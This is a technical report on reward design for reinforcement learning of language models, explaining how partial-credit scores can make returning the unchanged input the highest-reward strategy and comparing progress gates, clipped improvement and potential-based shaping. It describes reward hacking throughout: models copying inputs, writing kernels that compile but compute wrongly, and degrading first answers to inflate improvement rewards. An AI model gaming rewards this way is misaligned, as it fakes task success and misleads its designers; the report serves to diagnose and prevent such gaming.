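# Progress-gated rewards: paying partial credit only when it beats a trivial baseline

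## How a partial score can reward doing nothing

Designers often give systems that learn by trial and error credit for partly finished work, because complete success is too rare to learn from. On some tasks, however, the unchanged input already gets most of that credit, so training tends to produce a system that returns its input. A progress-gated reward addresses this by giving partial credit only when the work scores higher than an answer that takes no skill to produce, such as the unchanged input.

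### Terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and changes so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on the current situation, often with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, which is the average reward it would receive over very many tries.

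*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the policy and each token it writes (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The reward is typically zero until the answer ends, when the model receives a single number for the whole answer. Policy-gradient training samples answers from the model and adjusts its parameters to make the tokens of good answers more probable and the tokens of bad answers less probable.

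"Good" needs a yardstick, and in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the yardstick is the model's other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and each answer then receives a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

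*OR Else* (2026) explains that an answer's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's mean and negative if it is below. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Training of this kind raises whatever the reward measures, which may not be what the designer cares about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines the resulting behaviour, also called reward hacking, as satisfying the objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the article's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which also leaves the bottom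 face high off the table and is much easier than picking the block up and setting it on the other. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which found a high reward, as it should.

### Why designers pay for partial success

The reward that looks safest is all-or-nothing, giving 1 for complete success and 0 for everything else. A partial score grades the answer between 0 and 1. *RefineRL* (2026), on competitive programming, defines both. Its pass-or-fail reward gives 1 only to a program that passes every test. Its linear reward is the fraction of tests that the program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes the first six of ten tests and fails the seventh earns 0.6 instead of 0.

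The difference matters most when the policy is weak. Under a pass-or-fail rule in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 sampled answers earned any reward. Some of the rest scored as high as 0.92 on the underlying checklist but still received zero. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer receives zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers is all successes or all failures as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that each answer succeeds. With a success rate of one in ten and groups of eight, that is 43 per cent. In the paper's measurements, 18.34 per cent of groups were all zeros.

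How much a success-only reward helps depends on where the policy starts. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), such a reward raised a video model's score on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the same kind of reward barely changed the model's score, which went from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero.

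*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studies agents that work over several turns. Training with an all-or-nothing reward left the agent worse than before in four of five runs, while a graded reward spread evenly over the turns improved it in four of five. A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96 per cent of the graded reward's advantage. The paper concludes that the gain comes from having any usable difference in score within groups where every attempt fails. Designers who cannot build a fine-grained scorer can therefore still benefit from partial credit. But it also means that GRPO will act on small differences in score whatever their origin, including the difference between an untouched input and a botched attempt to improve it.

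Yang and colleagues point out that each component a designer adds to a reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics processors. Many kernels needed only a syntax fix to work but still earned 0, which discouraged the model from writing similar ones. When the researchers rewarded intermediate steps such as successful compilation, the model wrote kernels that compiled but did not necessarily compute the right thing. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), rewarding the raw fraction of tests passed gave worse results on programming problems than rewarding the outcome alone, especially on the harder benchmarks. The paper attributes this to poor calibration of the partial score, and it does not report how much of the loss, if any, came from programs that gamed the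 tests.

### A table with ten bad cells

Suppose a policy receives a table of 100 cells, 10 of them corrupted, and must return a corrected version. Its reward is the share of cells in the returned table that are right.

Returning the table untouched scores 0.90. This is the trivial baseline, the score of an answer that needs no skill. An honest attempt at repair does better or worse than that. One time in five it fixes everything and scores 1.00. The other four times it does net damage, overwriting more good cells than it mends, and scores 0.85. Its average is

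0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88.

Copying earns 0.90, while attempting a repair earns 0.88. A policy that starts out attempting every repair can therefore raise its expected reward by attempting fewer, without getting any better at repair.

Suppose GRPO samples ten answers from a policy that copies half the time, and the honest attempts produce exactly the expected mix of outcomes. The group's mean reward is 0.89, with a standard deviation of about 0.044.

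| Answer | Number in group | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 5 | 0.90 | +0.01 | +0.23 |
| Complete repair | 1 | 1.00 | +0.11 | +2.52 |
| Failed repair | 4 | 0.85 | −0.04 | −0.92 |

The complete repair has by far the largest advantage. If the model can detect how the choices behind it differ from those in the failed attempts, training will strengthen those choices and raise the success rate, and attempting a repair may come to earn more on average than copying before the model settles on copying. But all five honest attempts involved editing the table, and their advantages average −0.23, compared with +0.23 for the copies. As long as the model cannot distinguish a promising repair from a bad one, the main thing it can learn from this group is not to edit the table.

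The drift also reinforces itself, because a policy that seldom attempts repairs gets little practice at them. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation there is small. The same happens when nearly all the answers are copies. With seven copies and one real attempt in a group of eight, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails. A success earns 0.10 more than copying and a failure only 0.05 less, but the division removes that difference, because a lone outlier in a group of eight always lies the same number of standard deviations from the mean. An attempt has a higher expected reward than copying if it succeeds more than a third of the time, but in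 a group like this one, training favours it only if it succeeds more than half the time.

The raw score in the example has its maximum in the right place, since a policy that repaired every table would earn 1.00, more than any policy that copies. But for a policy with a success rate of one in five, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy, and moving from copying to competent repair lowers the score before raising it.

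### When copying wins

The general condition is that the trivial answer scores above the average honest attempt. Write b for the trivial baseline, q for the chance that an honest attempt succeeds completely, and f for the average score of an attempt that fails. Copying then has the higher expected reward when

b > q + (1 − q) × f, or equivalently q < (b − f) / (1 − f).

With b = 0.90 and f = 0.85, the right-hand side of the second form is 1/3, and a success rate of 1/5 is below that.

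If 50 of the cells are corrupted instead of 10, and a failed attempt still leaves five fewer cells correct, the baseline drops to 0.50, a failure scores 0.45, and the success rate needed to beat copying drops to one in eleven. The same policy, succeeding one time in five, now averages 0.56 by trying, which beats copying. The exploit is therefore most likely when the input is already nearly right and the policy is still weak. It also requires that failed attempts lower the score on average. If a failed repair fixed a few cells on average and broke none, f would be above b and trying would beat copying at any success rate.

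*RefineRL* also proposes squaring the fraction of tests passed, so that the early tests count for less, but this helps little. With the table's numbers, squaring lowers the copy's score to 0.81 and the average honest attempt's to about 0.78, and the success rate needed to beat copying falls only from 33 to 32 per cent.

In query rewriting, where a model rephrases a search query so that a search engine will find better documents, a weak model can score higher by copying the original query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, scored queries by how well the first ten results ranked the relevant documents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the original queries averaged 0.6633. Rewrites by Qwen3-4B, the small model the researchers went on to train, averaged 0.6366 before that training. Wang and colleagues observed that models fine-tuned on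 such data tend to settle on copying, which they call a "deceptive local optimum". GPT-4.1 averaged 0.7118 on the same queries, so it would have had no such incentive. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored below the original queries, although both are far more capable in general than a small open model, so the incentive to copy depends on how well a model does the particular task.

Baronio and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which honest attempts earn nothing. When their model could not write a correct kernel, the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and the group-relative advantage reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers first responded by starting from a stronger model. This addresses the q term of the condition, and is reasonable where a stronger model exists and the budget allows it. The other term is b, the credit that an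 answer inherits from its input. *RECIPE* (2026) identifies this problem in models that continue a partly written procedure. A score for the whole procedure includes whatever the earlier steps had already earned, so a model can inflate it by paraphrasing them.

The condition also occurs outside tables. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ProductConsistency* (2026) report the exploit in image editing, where models returned the input picture almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues report it in query rewriting, and Baronio and colleagues in GPU code, where small models copied the reference program. Programming problems allow a similar exploit, since a program that prints one constant passes every test that expects that constant.

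A designer who cannot wait for a better policy has to change the reward, and there are three main ways to do it. A progress gate keeps the partial score but gives no reward until the score exceeds the trivial baseline, by a set margin if necessary. Potential-based shaping keeps the reward for the final result and adds rewards for progress towards it, in a form that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. The third option is to reward only complete success and accept that all other attempts earn zero.

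## Paying only for improvement over a trivial baseline

If the policy returns the table unchanged, 90 cells are correct, but the policy produced none of them. The reward should depend on what the policy improved, so a progress gate gives none for matching the input's score of 0.90. The rule is easy to apply because the designer only has to score the untouched input once per task and doesn't need a way to detect copies. An answer that replaces one wrong value with another isn't a copy, but it still scores 0.90 and gets no reward. Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, a gate gives some reward for a partial repair.

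"Progress gate" is this report's descriptive name rather than a standard term, and researchers use similar words for other things. In *Tev* (2026), partial credit is "prerequisite-gated", meaning that a step's credit cannot exceed the lowest score among the steps it depends on. The "progress rewards" in *ProCredit* (2026) are changes in progress from one turn to the next, which makes them a form of potential-based shaping. The "gated total reward" in *StructReward* (2026) is an outcome gate, which counts credit for intermediate steps only if the final answer is correct. None of these compares the score with what a trivial answer would earn.

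### Three formulas

Write s for the partial score of an answer; b is again the trivial baseline. A designer who wants to reward improvement could use any of these:

- plain difference: s − b
- clipped improvement: max(0, s − b) / (1 − b)
- hard gate: s if s > b + m, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by 1 − b makes a complete success worth 1 whatever the baseline was. In the hard gate, an answer must beat the baseline by the margin m before it earns anything. The rewards below are for the table of 100 cells with m = 0. They include a new case, the half repair, in which the policy fixes six of the ten bad cells and breaks one good one.

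| Answer | Score | Plain difference | Clipped improvement | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed repair | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Half repair | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Complete repair | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The clipped improvement and the hard gate give zero reward to the same answers, but the clipped improvement rewards a complete repair twice as much as a half repair, while the hard gate rewards it only about 5 per cent more. Suppose a group of ten answers contains one complete repair, one half repair and eight answers that earn nothing. Under the hard gate, the complete repair has an advantage of +2.06 and the half repair +1.94, so GRPO reinforces them almost equally. Under the clipped improvement, the advantages are +2.65 and +1.09. The clipped improvement is therefore usually the better choice for a designer who wants the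 policy to make complete repairs.

### Why subtraction alone changes nothing

The plain difference looks as if it should be enough, since copying now earns zero. But an honest attempt, which succeeds one time in five, now earns less than zero on average:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.02.

Copying still earns the highest average reward, by the same 0.02 as before, because subtracting 0.90 from every answer's reward lowered all the averages equally.

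The training signal in GRPO does not change either. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so they share one b. Subtracting b from every reward lowers the group's mean by b and has no effect on the standard deviation, so

((s − b) − (mean of s − b)) / (standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

The right-hand side is the advantage the answer would have had without the subtraction. *EnGRICH* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that neither subtracting a constant from every reward nor centring rewards on the group's mean changes the difference between any two answers' rewards.

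Nor does it help to switch to a policy-gradient method that has no group mean. Such a method raises the log-probability of each sampled answer y to a prompt x in proportion to its reward. On average, the part of the update that comes from the constant b is

b × Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b × ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b × ∇ 1 = 0,

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a bonus or fine that is the same for every answer has nothing to push against. It can still make the updates less noisy, and for that reason researchers in reinforcement learning routinely subtract a constant, which they also call a baseline. That baseline has a different job from the trivial baseline of a progress gate.

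*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close to testing this with an experiment that replaces the group mean in GRPO with a constant, either 0 or 1. With 0, only correct answers produce updates, and with 1, only incorrect ones do. Both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO, although the paper notes that earlier work had found an advantage in learning only from incorrect answers. The rewards marked answers as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't involve partial credit, but it offers some reassurance that the cancellation carries over to finite samples.

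The division by 1 − b cancels in GRPO too, because it scales the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. In a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it multiplies improvements by ten for a table with a baseline of 0.90 but only doubles them for a table with a baseline of 0.50.

All of this assumes that b is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If the answer influences b, b no longer cancels, and the policy can increase its reward by lowering its own baseline.

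### What the clip does

Clipping makes an honest attempt earn more on average than copying. A failed repair now earns 0 instead of −0.05, so an honest attempt averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, while copying earns 0. Because an attempt can never earn less than 0, trying beats copying on average whenever the success rate is above zero, whereas with the raw score the success rate had to be above one in three.

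It is worth being exact about which part of the formula is responsible. For any score,

max(0, s − b) = max(s, b) − b,

and the b at the end is a constant of the kind that cancels. So training on the clipped improvement amounts to training on the raw score with every score below 0.90 raised to 0.90. A designer could leave out the subtraction altogether and simply put a floor under the score. An honest attempt would then average 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92, which is more than 0.90.

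In the group of ten answers from the previous section, the advantages become:

| Answer | Number in group | Advantage on raw score or plain difference | Advantage on clipped improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 5 | +0.23 | −0.33 |
| Complete repair | 1 | +2.52 | +3.00 |
| Failed repair | 4 | −0.92 | −0.33 |
| Average of the five attempts | | −0.23 | +0.33 |

Even a model that cannot tell a promising repair from a bad one now learns from this group that it should edit the table.

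The clip also deals with the trap that appears when nearly all outputs are copies. In a group of seven copies and one attempt, the raw score penalised a failed attempt as heavily as it rewarded a successful one. With the clipped improvement, a successful attempt still gets an advantage of +2.65, but a failed one earns the same reward as the copies, so all the advantages are zero. The failure then doesn't discourage further attempts, but the model learns nothing from the group, and such groups can become common.

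A repair that wrecks half the table earns the same reward as leaving the table untouched, so a policy trained this way has no reason to limit the damage when it fails. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the user can reject a bad repair. A user who can check the result and fall back on the original when the repair has made things worse ends up with max(s, b), so the clipped improvement measures exactly how much the policy helps them. This describes a programmer with a test suite fairly well. If the user has to accept whatever comes back, failed repairs do harm that the reward doesn't count.

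### Gates and unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward used in training. The proxy is hackable, or gameable, if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

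Suppose the designer of the table task cares only about complete repairs. The raw score is then hackable. A policy that switches from attempting repairs to copying raises its average score from 0.88 to 0.90, while its rate of complete repairs falls from 0.20 to 0. The clipped improvement also falls from 0.20 to 0, matching the true reward, so it gives the policy no incentive to make this switch.

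A gate achieves this by ignoring some differences in the raw score. The small difference between 0.85 and 0.90 made copying the safer choice, but under the gate both scores receive zero reward. Ideally, the gated reward is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification of the raw one, meaning that it turns some strict preferences between policies into ties and reverses none.

The clipped improvement is not a simplification of the raw score, because it reverses the order of two policies. Attempting has a lower average score than copying but a higher average clipped improvement. The gate never ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, but the definition compares policies by their average reward over many possible answers, and averages can change order even when individual rewards do not. The gate depends on this reversal to favor attempting over copying.

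The same mechanism can produce unwanted reversals. Suppose a careful policy always returns a half repair, while a reckless one completes the repair six times in ten and otherwise leaves only 10 cells correct. The careful policy has the higher average score, 0.95 to 0.64, but the lower average clipped improvement, 0.50 to 0.60. The gate therefore favors the reckless policy, even though a designer who cares about every cell and cannot restore the original would prefer the careful one. For a designer who cares only about complete repairs, the gate rewards the careful policy too much. That policy averages 0.50 without ever finishing a table, while the honest policy that succeeds one time in five averages 0.20. Above the baseline, the reward still depends on the partial score, including any faults in it.

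A cleverer gate mostly can't avoid this under Skalse and colleagues' definition. They prove that if a set of policies includes all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving all policies the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy visits each situation, so two rewards can rarely differ without conflicting somewhere. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, provided at least two of them behave differently, but a neural network whose probabilities can vary continuously is not choosing from a finite list.

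This result is less damning than it may sound because the definition of hackability is so strict, which Skalse and colleagues regard as its main limitation. A reward is hackable if some improvement in the proxy would make things worse, even though training may never find that improvement. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless conflicts in which the proxy undervalues an excellent policy. The practical question for a gate is therefore which exploits are easy to reach. Copying is about as easy as an exploit can be, and the gate removes its reward. Whether the policy then learns to produce something only slightly better than a copy depends on the task and the margin.

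### Image editing

The best measurements of what happens when a designer takes away the credit for copying come from image editing, although the remedy there was not a baseline gate. Zhao and colleagues trained an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, on two scores from a judge model. Execution (E) measures how well the edit carries out the instruction, and consistency (C) measures how well it preserves everything the instruction left alone. Their initial reward was the average of the two:

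0.5 × E + 0.5 × C.

An unchanged picture has perfect consistency. If its execution score is 0, it earns 0.5, and a real edit has to satisfy E + C > 1 to do better. The model learned to hand back the input. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 reduces the copy's reward to 0.4, which Zhao and colleagues found helped only slightly with the underlying problem. They then adopted a product, which they call Consistency-Modulated Execution:

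E × (0.6 + 0.4 × C).

Now an edit that executes nothing earns nothing, however faithfully it preserves the picture. Zhao and colleagues compared the formulas using the same judge model, and evaluated the results on two benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit:

| Reward used in training | GEdit: following the instruction | GEdit: picture quality | GEdit: overall | ImgEdit: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
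| None (the original model) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × E + 0.5 × C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × E + 0.4 × C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4 × C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The equal-weight run clearly shows the exploit. Picture quality rose, as expected of a model that returns the user's own photograph, and instruction-following almost vanished. Changing only the formula turned a loss of 6.48 points into a gain of 0.30. The table has one figure per formula and no measure of spread, so the small gain might not replicate, but the collapse is far too large to be noise.

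The table of 100 cells has the same structure. If the policy fixes a share E of the bad cells and leaves a share C of the good cells intact, the raw score is 0.1 × E + 0.9 × C. This is a weighted sum with even worse weights than those Zhao and colleagues started with. The product E × C would give a copy 0, as a gate does, but it differs from a gate in several ways.

The product requires a separate score for the part of the job that a copy leaves undone. This score is easy to compute for cells if the designer knows which ones are bad, but for pictures it requires a judge model that can detect whether the edit happened. A baseline gate needs only the total score. But the product has no flat region, because any edit with a positive E earns something, so the model can learn from the difference between a poor attempt and a slightly better one.

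The product also rewards work that does more harm than good. Suppose a failed repair fixes four of the ten bad cells and breaks nine of the ninety good ones, leaving 85 correct. Its reward is 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.38. A policy that fixes all ten and breaks half of the good cells leaves 55 correct and earns 0.80. A gate gives no reward in either case, because the untouched table had 90 correct cells. The product is therefore a good choice where overediting is rare or easy to spot, but a poor one where every broken cell matters.

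*ProductConsistency* reports the same failure with a different score, and a gate could not have fixed it. The task was to place a product in a new scene without altering the product. As an alternative to their main reward, the researchers tested one that measured how similar the product looked in the input and the output, and the model learned to maximise it by reproducing the input image. This version achieved the best similarity scores in the comparison, but its aesthetics score, as judged by GPT-5.1, fell to 5.39, from 8.25 for the original model.

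Here the copy already has the highest possible score (b = 1), so no answer can beat the baseline and a gate would never give any reward. The researchers' main reward instead compares a description of the original product with another model's description of the product in the edited image, and combines this score with a check on the text printed on the product. With that reward, the aesthetics score was 8.34. A copy presumably does well on the description comparison too, but a product description mostly leaves out the surrounding scene, so a competent edit can score about as well and the model gains little by copying.

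### Rewards for measured change

Some training methods reward a change against a reference point, which resembles gating but may not be direct evidence for it. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite documents so that a search engine would rank them better. They measured ranking with nDCG@5, which is high when the relevant documents come near the top of the first five results. To score a rewrite, they replaced the current version of the document in the index, held every other document fixed, and calculated the change in nDCG@5 for each query. The reward was the average change over queries for which the document was relevant plus the average change over queries for which it wasn't.

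This reward is an unclipped difference. All the rewrites of one document compete against the same index, so the subtracted term is the same for all of them. Because the researchers trained with GRPO, that term cancels, and the raw nDCG would have given the same advantages.

The training did work. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model as the search engine, average nDCG@5 (on a scale of 100) was 58.35 for the original documents, 64.23 for rewrites by the untrained models and 67.94 after training. In most of these settings, even the untrained rewrites beat the originals, so copying had no advantage. One exception was code with Qwen3-Embedding-4B as the search engine, where the untrained rewrites scored 82.97 and the originals 83.43. A policy that returned the code unchanged would have had a slight edge at the start, yet training still raised the score to 84.63. A reward that favours copying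 at the outset therefore does not always lead to copying, though the edge here was only about half a point, and a model instructed to rewrite may seldom produce a copy to be rewarded for.

Uzan and colleagues also compared several versions of the reward, varying whether it used rankings or similarity scores and whether it included the irrelevant queries. They did not compare versions with and without a baseline subtracted.

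Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, did use a clip. Their model edits programs that search for better solutions to open mathematical problems, and each edit starts from an earlier program, the parent. For some problems they rescale the result so that a chosen poor value U becomes 0 and a chosen good value L becomes 1. Where lower results are better, the reward is

3 × [(U − result) / (U − L)]^α,

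with the quantity in square brackets clipped to lie between 0 and 1. A result worse than U earns nothing. The exponent α, if it is above 1, concentrates the reward on results near L.

They tried two settings on the third autocorrelation inequality problem, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three runs per setting. The starting program's result was 3.1586, and lower is better.

| Setting | Mean of the runs' best results | Best result |
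|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| U = 3.2, L = 1.4557, α = 3 | 1.6535 | 1.6231 |
| U = 2.5, L = 1.5, α = 1 | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |

With U = 2.5 the starting program earns nothing, as it would under a gate with a generous margin. With U = 3.2 it falls just inside the range that earns a reward, although the exponent reduces that reward to almost nothing. The U = 2.5 setting, which works like a gate, did better. But L and α also differed between the two settings, and Wang, Su and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the exponent, which they think was too aggressive for a small model. They also mention that this model was already getting results between 1.8 and 2.0 by the twentieth step, far below either value of U, so the lower clip probably had little effect on the outcome.

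It could not have stopped the model from copying in any case, because U stays fixed while the parent programs improve. A model that returned a parent with a result of 1.7 would get most of the reward. Wang, Su and colleagues add a separate penalty of −0.3 for an edit that leaves the program unchanged or reproduces any other program in the database, ignoring comments. They describe the penalty as crucial, because most edits to a program near the best-known result don't improve it. A program that crashes gets −0.2, and one that runs but gives an invalid solution gets −0.1. Failing therefore scores better than copying under this scheme, whereas a gate gives no reward for either.

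This kind of penalty depends on recognising copies, and *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) shows how it can miss some. A model had to produce a tag whose hydrophobicity (its tendency to repel water) complemented that of an input sequence, so an input at 0.3 called for a tag at 0.7. Copying does well when the input is near 0.5, where it is almost its own complement. The designers subtracted 2 points from a reward of up to 10 when the output matched the input, but only if the input was more than 0.1 away from 0.5. By their formula, copying an input of 0.45 scores 8.2 with no penalty, while copying an input of 0.39 scores 3.8, or 1.8 after the penalty. A gate set at the copy's own score would have given no reward for either.

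A bonus for beating a reference is weaker still. *ImpRIF* (2026), on following complex instructions, adds a bonus of max(0, s − s*), where s* is the score of a stronger model's answer. This is a clipped improvement, but it is added to the full score, so an answer that falls short of the reference still earns its full score. If this rule were applied to the table with 0.90 as the reference, a complete repair would earn 1.10 and a failed one 0.85. An honest attempt would average 0.90, the same as a copy.

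### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare training the same model on the same task with and without a gate at a trivial baseline. The argument for the gate rests on arithmetic, which is sound but limited, and on experiments with related rewards.

The nearest is an ablation by Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*. Their model draws a box around part of an object in a picture, such as the handle of a mug, then criticises its own answer and draws a final box. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, divided by the area that the two cover together. One component of the reward pays for improvement between the two boxes:

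max(0, final score − max(first score, λ × reference score)).

The reference score comes from a strong outside model, and λ is a constant that scales it. When the researchers removed the reference, the final box had only to beat the model's own first box. The first boxes' scores then fell close to zero, because a worse first box was easier to improve on.

The reference reduces how much the model can gain by deliberately making its first box useless. As a made-up example, suppose the final box scores 0.7 and an honest first attempt would score 0.6. Without the reference, the improvement reward is 0.1 after the honest attempt and 0.7 after a useless one. With a scaled reference of 0.5, the reward after the useless attempt falls to 0.2. That is still more than 0.1, but another part of the reward function rewards the accuracy of the first box, and the model would lose far more there than it gained.

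This experiment compares training with and without a fixed baseline, and the effect was drastic. The version without the reference still had a baseline, but the policy could lower it at will. The result is good evidence that the policy must not be able to influence b. Because both versions had a baseline and the clip, the experiment doesn't show how a clipped improvement compares with the raw score.

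A researcher could easily run this comparison by training a model on a task that it usually fails but where copying scores well. The model would be trained separately on the raw score, the plain difference from the baseline and the clipped improvement, with several runs of each. The first two rewards should give similar results apart from noise, which would check the set-up. The share of tasks completed, measured separately from any of the rewards, would then show whether the model had learned to do the task with the clipped reward.

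## Potential-based shaping and how it differs from a gate

On the table task, the policy produces one answer and gets one score. Many learning systems act over hundreds of steps, so a designer can reward progress along the way. If the agent is rewarded for each step toward the goal but not penalized for steps away from it, it can earn rewards forever by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

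### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent still learning to balance will hardly ever reach the goal by chance, so they rewarded it for moving towards the goal. They did not penalize it for moving away, so the agent learned to ride in circles, earning the reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer.

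Suppose each lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres further away, and the reward is one point per metre gained, with no deduction for metres lost. Every lap earns 10 points. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points, so an agent that keeps circling exceeds that total on its eleventh lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that lack a particular form, and proved that any reward with that form is safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal or the share of cells that are right. Since s already stands for the partial score, write x for the state before an action and x′ for the state after it. The shaping reward, which the designer adds to the ordinary or base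 reward, is

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1 and minus the distance as the potential, the bicycle earns 10 points on the approaching part of its lap and loses 10 on the rest.

### Why the best policies stay the same

Take an episode that passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_T. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

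Σ γ^t [γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t)] = Σ [γ^{t+1}Φ(x_{t+1}) − γ^tΦ(x_t)] = γ^TΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀),

where the sums run from t = 0 to T − 1. The potential of every state in between occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only its two ends survive. If terminal states have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(x₀). The policy has no influence on the state it starts from, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policies were best before are still best. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 does the same job as the terminal zero, because γ^TΦ(x_T) shrinks towards nothing as long as the potential is bounded.

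The same sum from the middle of an episode gives −Φ(x), where x is the current state. Shaping therefore lowers the long-run value of every action in that state by Φ(x). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this shift does not depend on the action. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

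If shaping doesn't change how policies rank, its only possible benefit is faster learning. The agent finds out immediately whether its last action helped, instead of inferring this from a reward many steps later. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training. A poor potential can slow learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a goal behind a wall, where a potential based on straight-line distance leads the agent into the wall. It also cites maze experiments from 2024 in which a reward based on the shortest path worked better.

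### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the potential to be zero in the last state. Otherwise, the term γ^TΦ(x_T) remains, and it varies with where the episode stops. The policy then gains by finishing in a high-potential state, whether or not the base reward favours that state. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, credit this condition to Grześ (2017) and describe it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite.

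*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that the condition has an awkward side effect when potentials are negative. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and an agent that started 10 metres away falls into a pit 8 metres from the goal, which ends the episode. The potential jumps from −8 to 0, so the agent gets a shaping reward of +8 for falling. The totals are still correct, because the agent collects 10 points of shaping reward however the episode ends. It gets 2 for the approach and 8 for the fall, or all 10 for reaching the goal. But the large reward at the pit can mislead a learner that doesn't yet have good estimates of those totals.

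*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in a grid world. Large negative potentials gave large positive shaping rewards at any terminal state, including the state the agent was in when an episode timed out. Some runs got stuck moving back and forth into a state where an earlier episode had timed out.

Müller and Kudenko avoid this by keeping the potential between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1. The step into the goal then always earns at least 0.1.

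### What shaping leaves in place

Shaping preserves the base reward's faults as well as its merits. On the raw score, copying the table beats an honest attempt by 0.02 on average. Shaping adds the same constant to both, whatever the potential, so copying stays ahead. If the model can't succeed more than one time in five, copying is its best option under both the raw score and the shaped reward.

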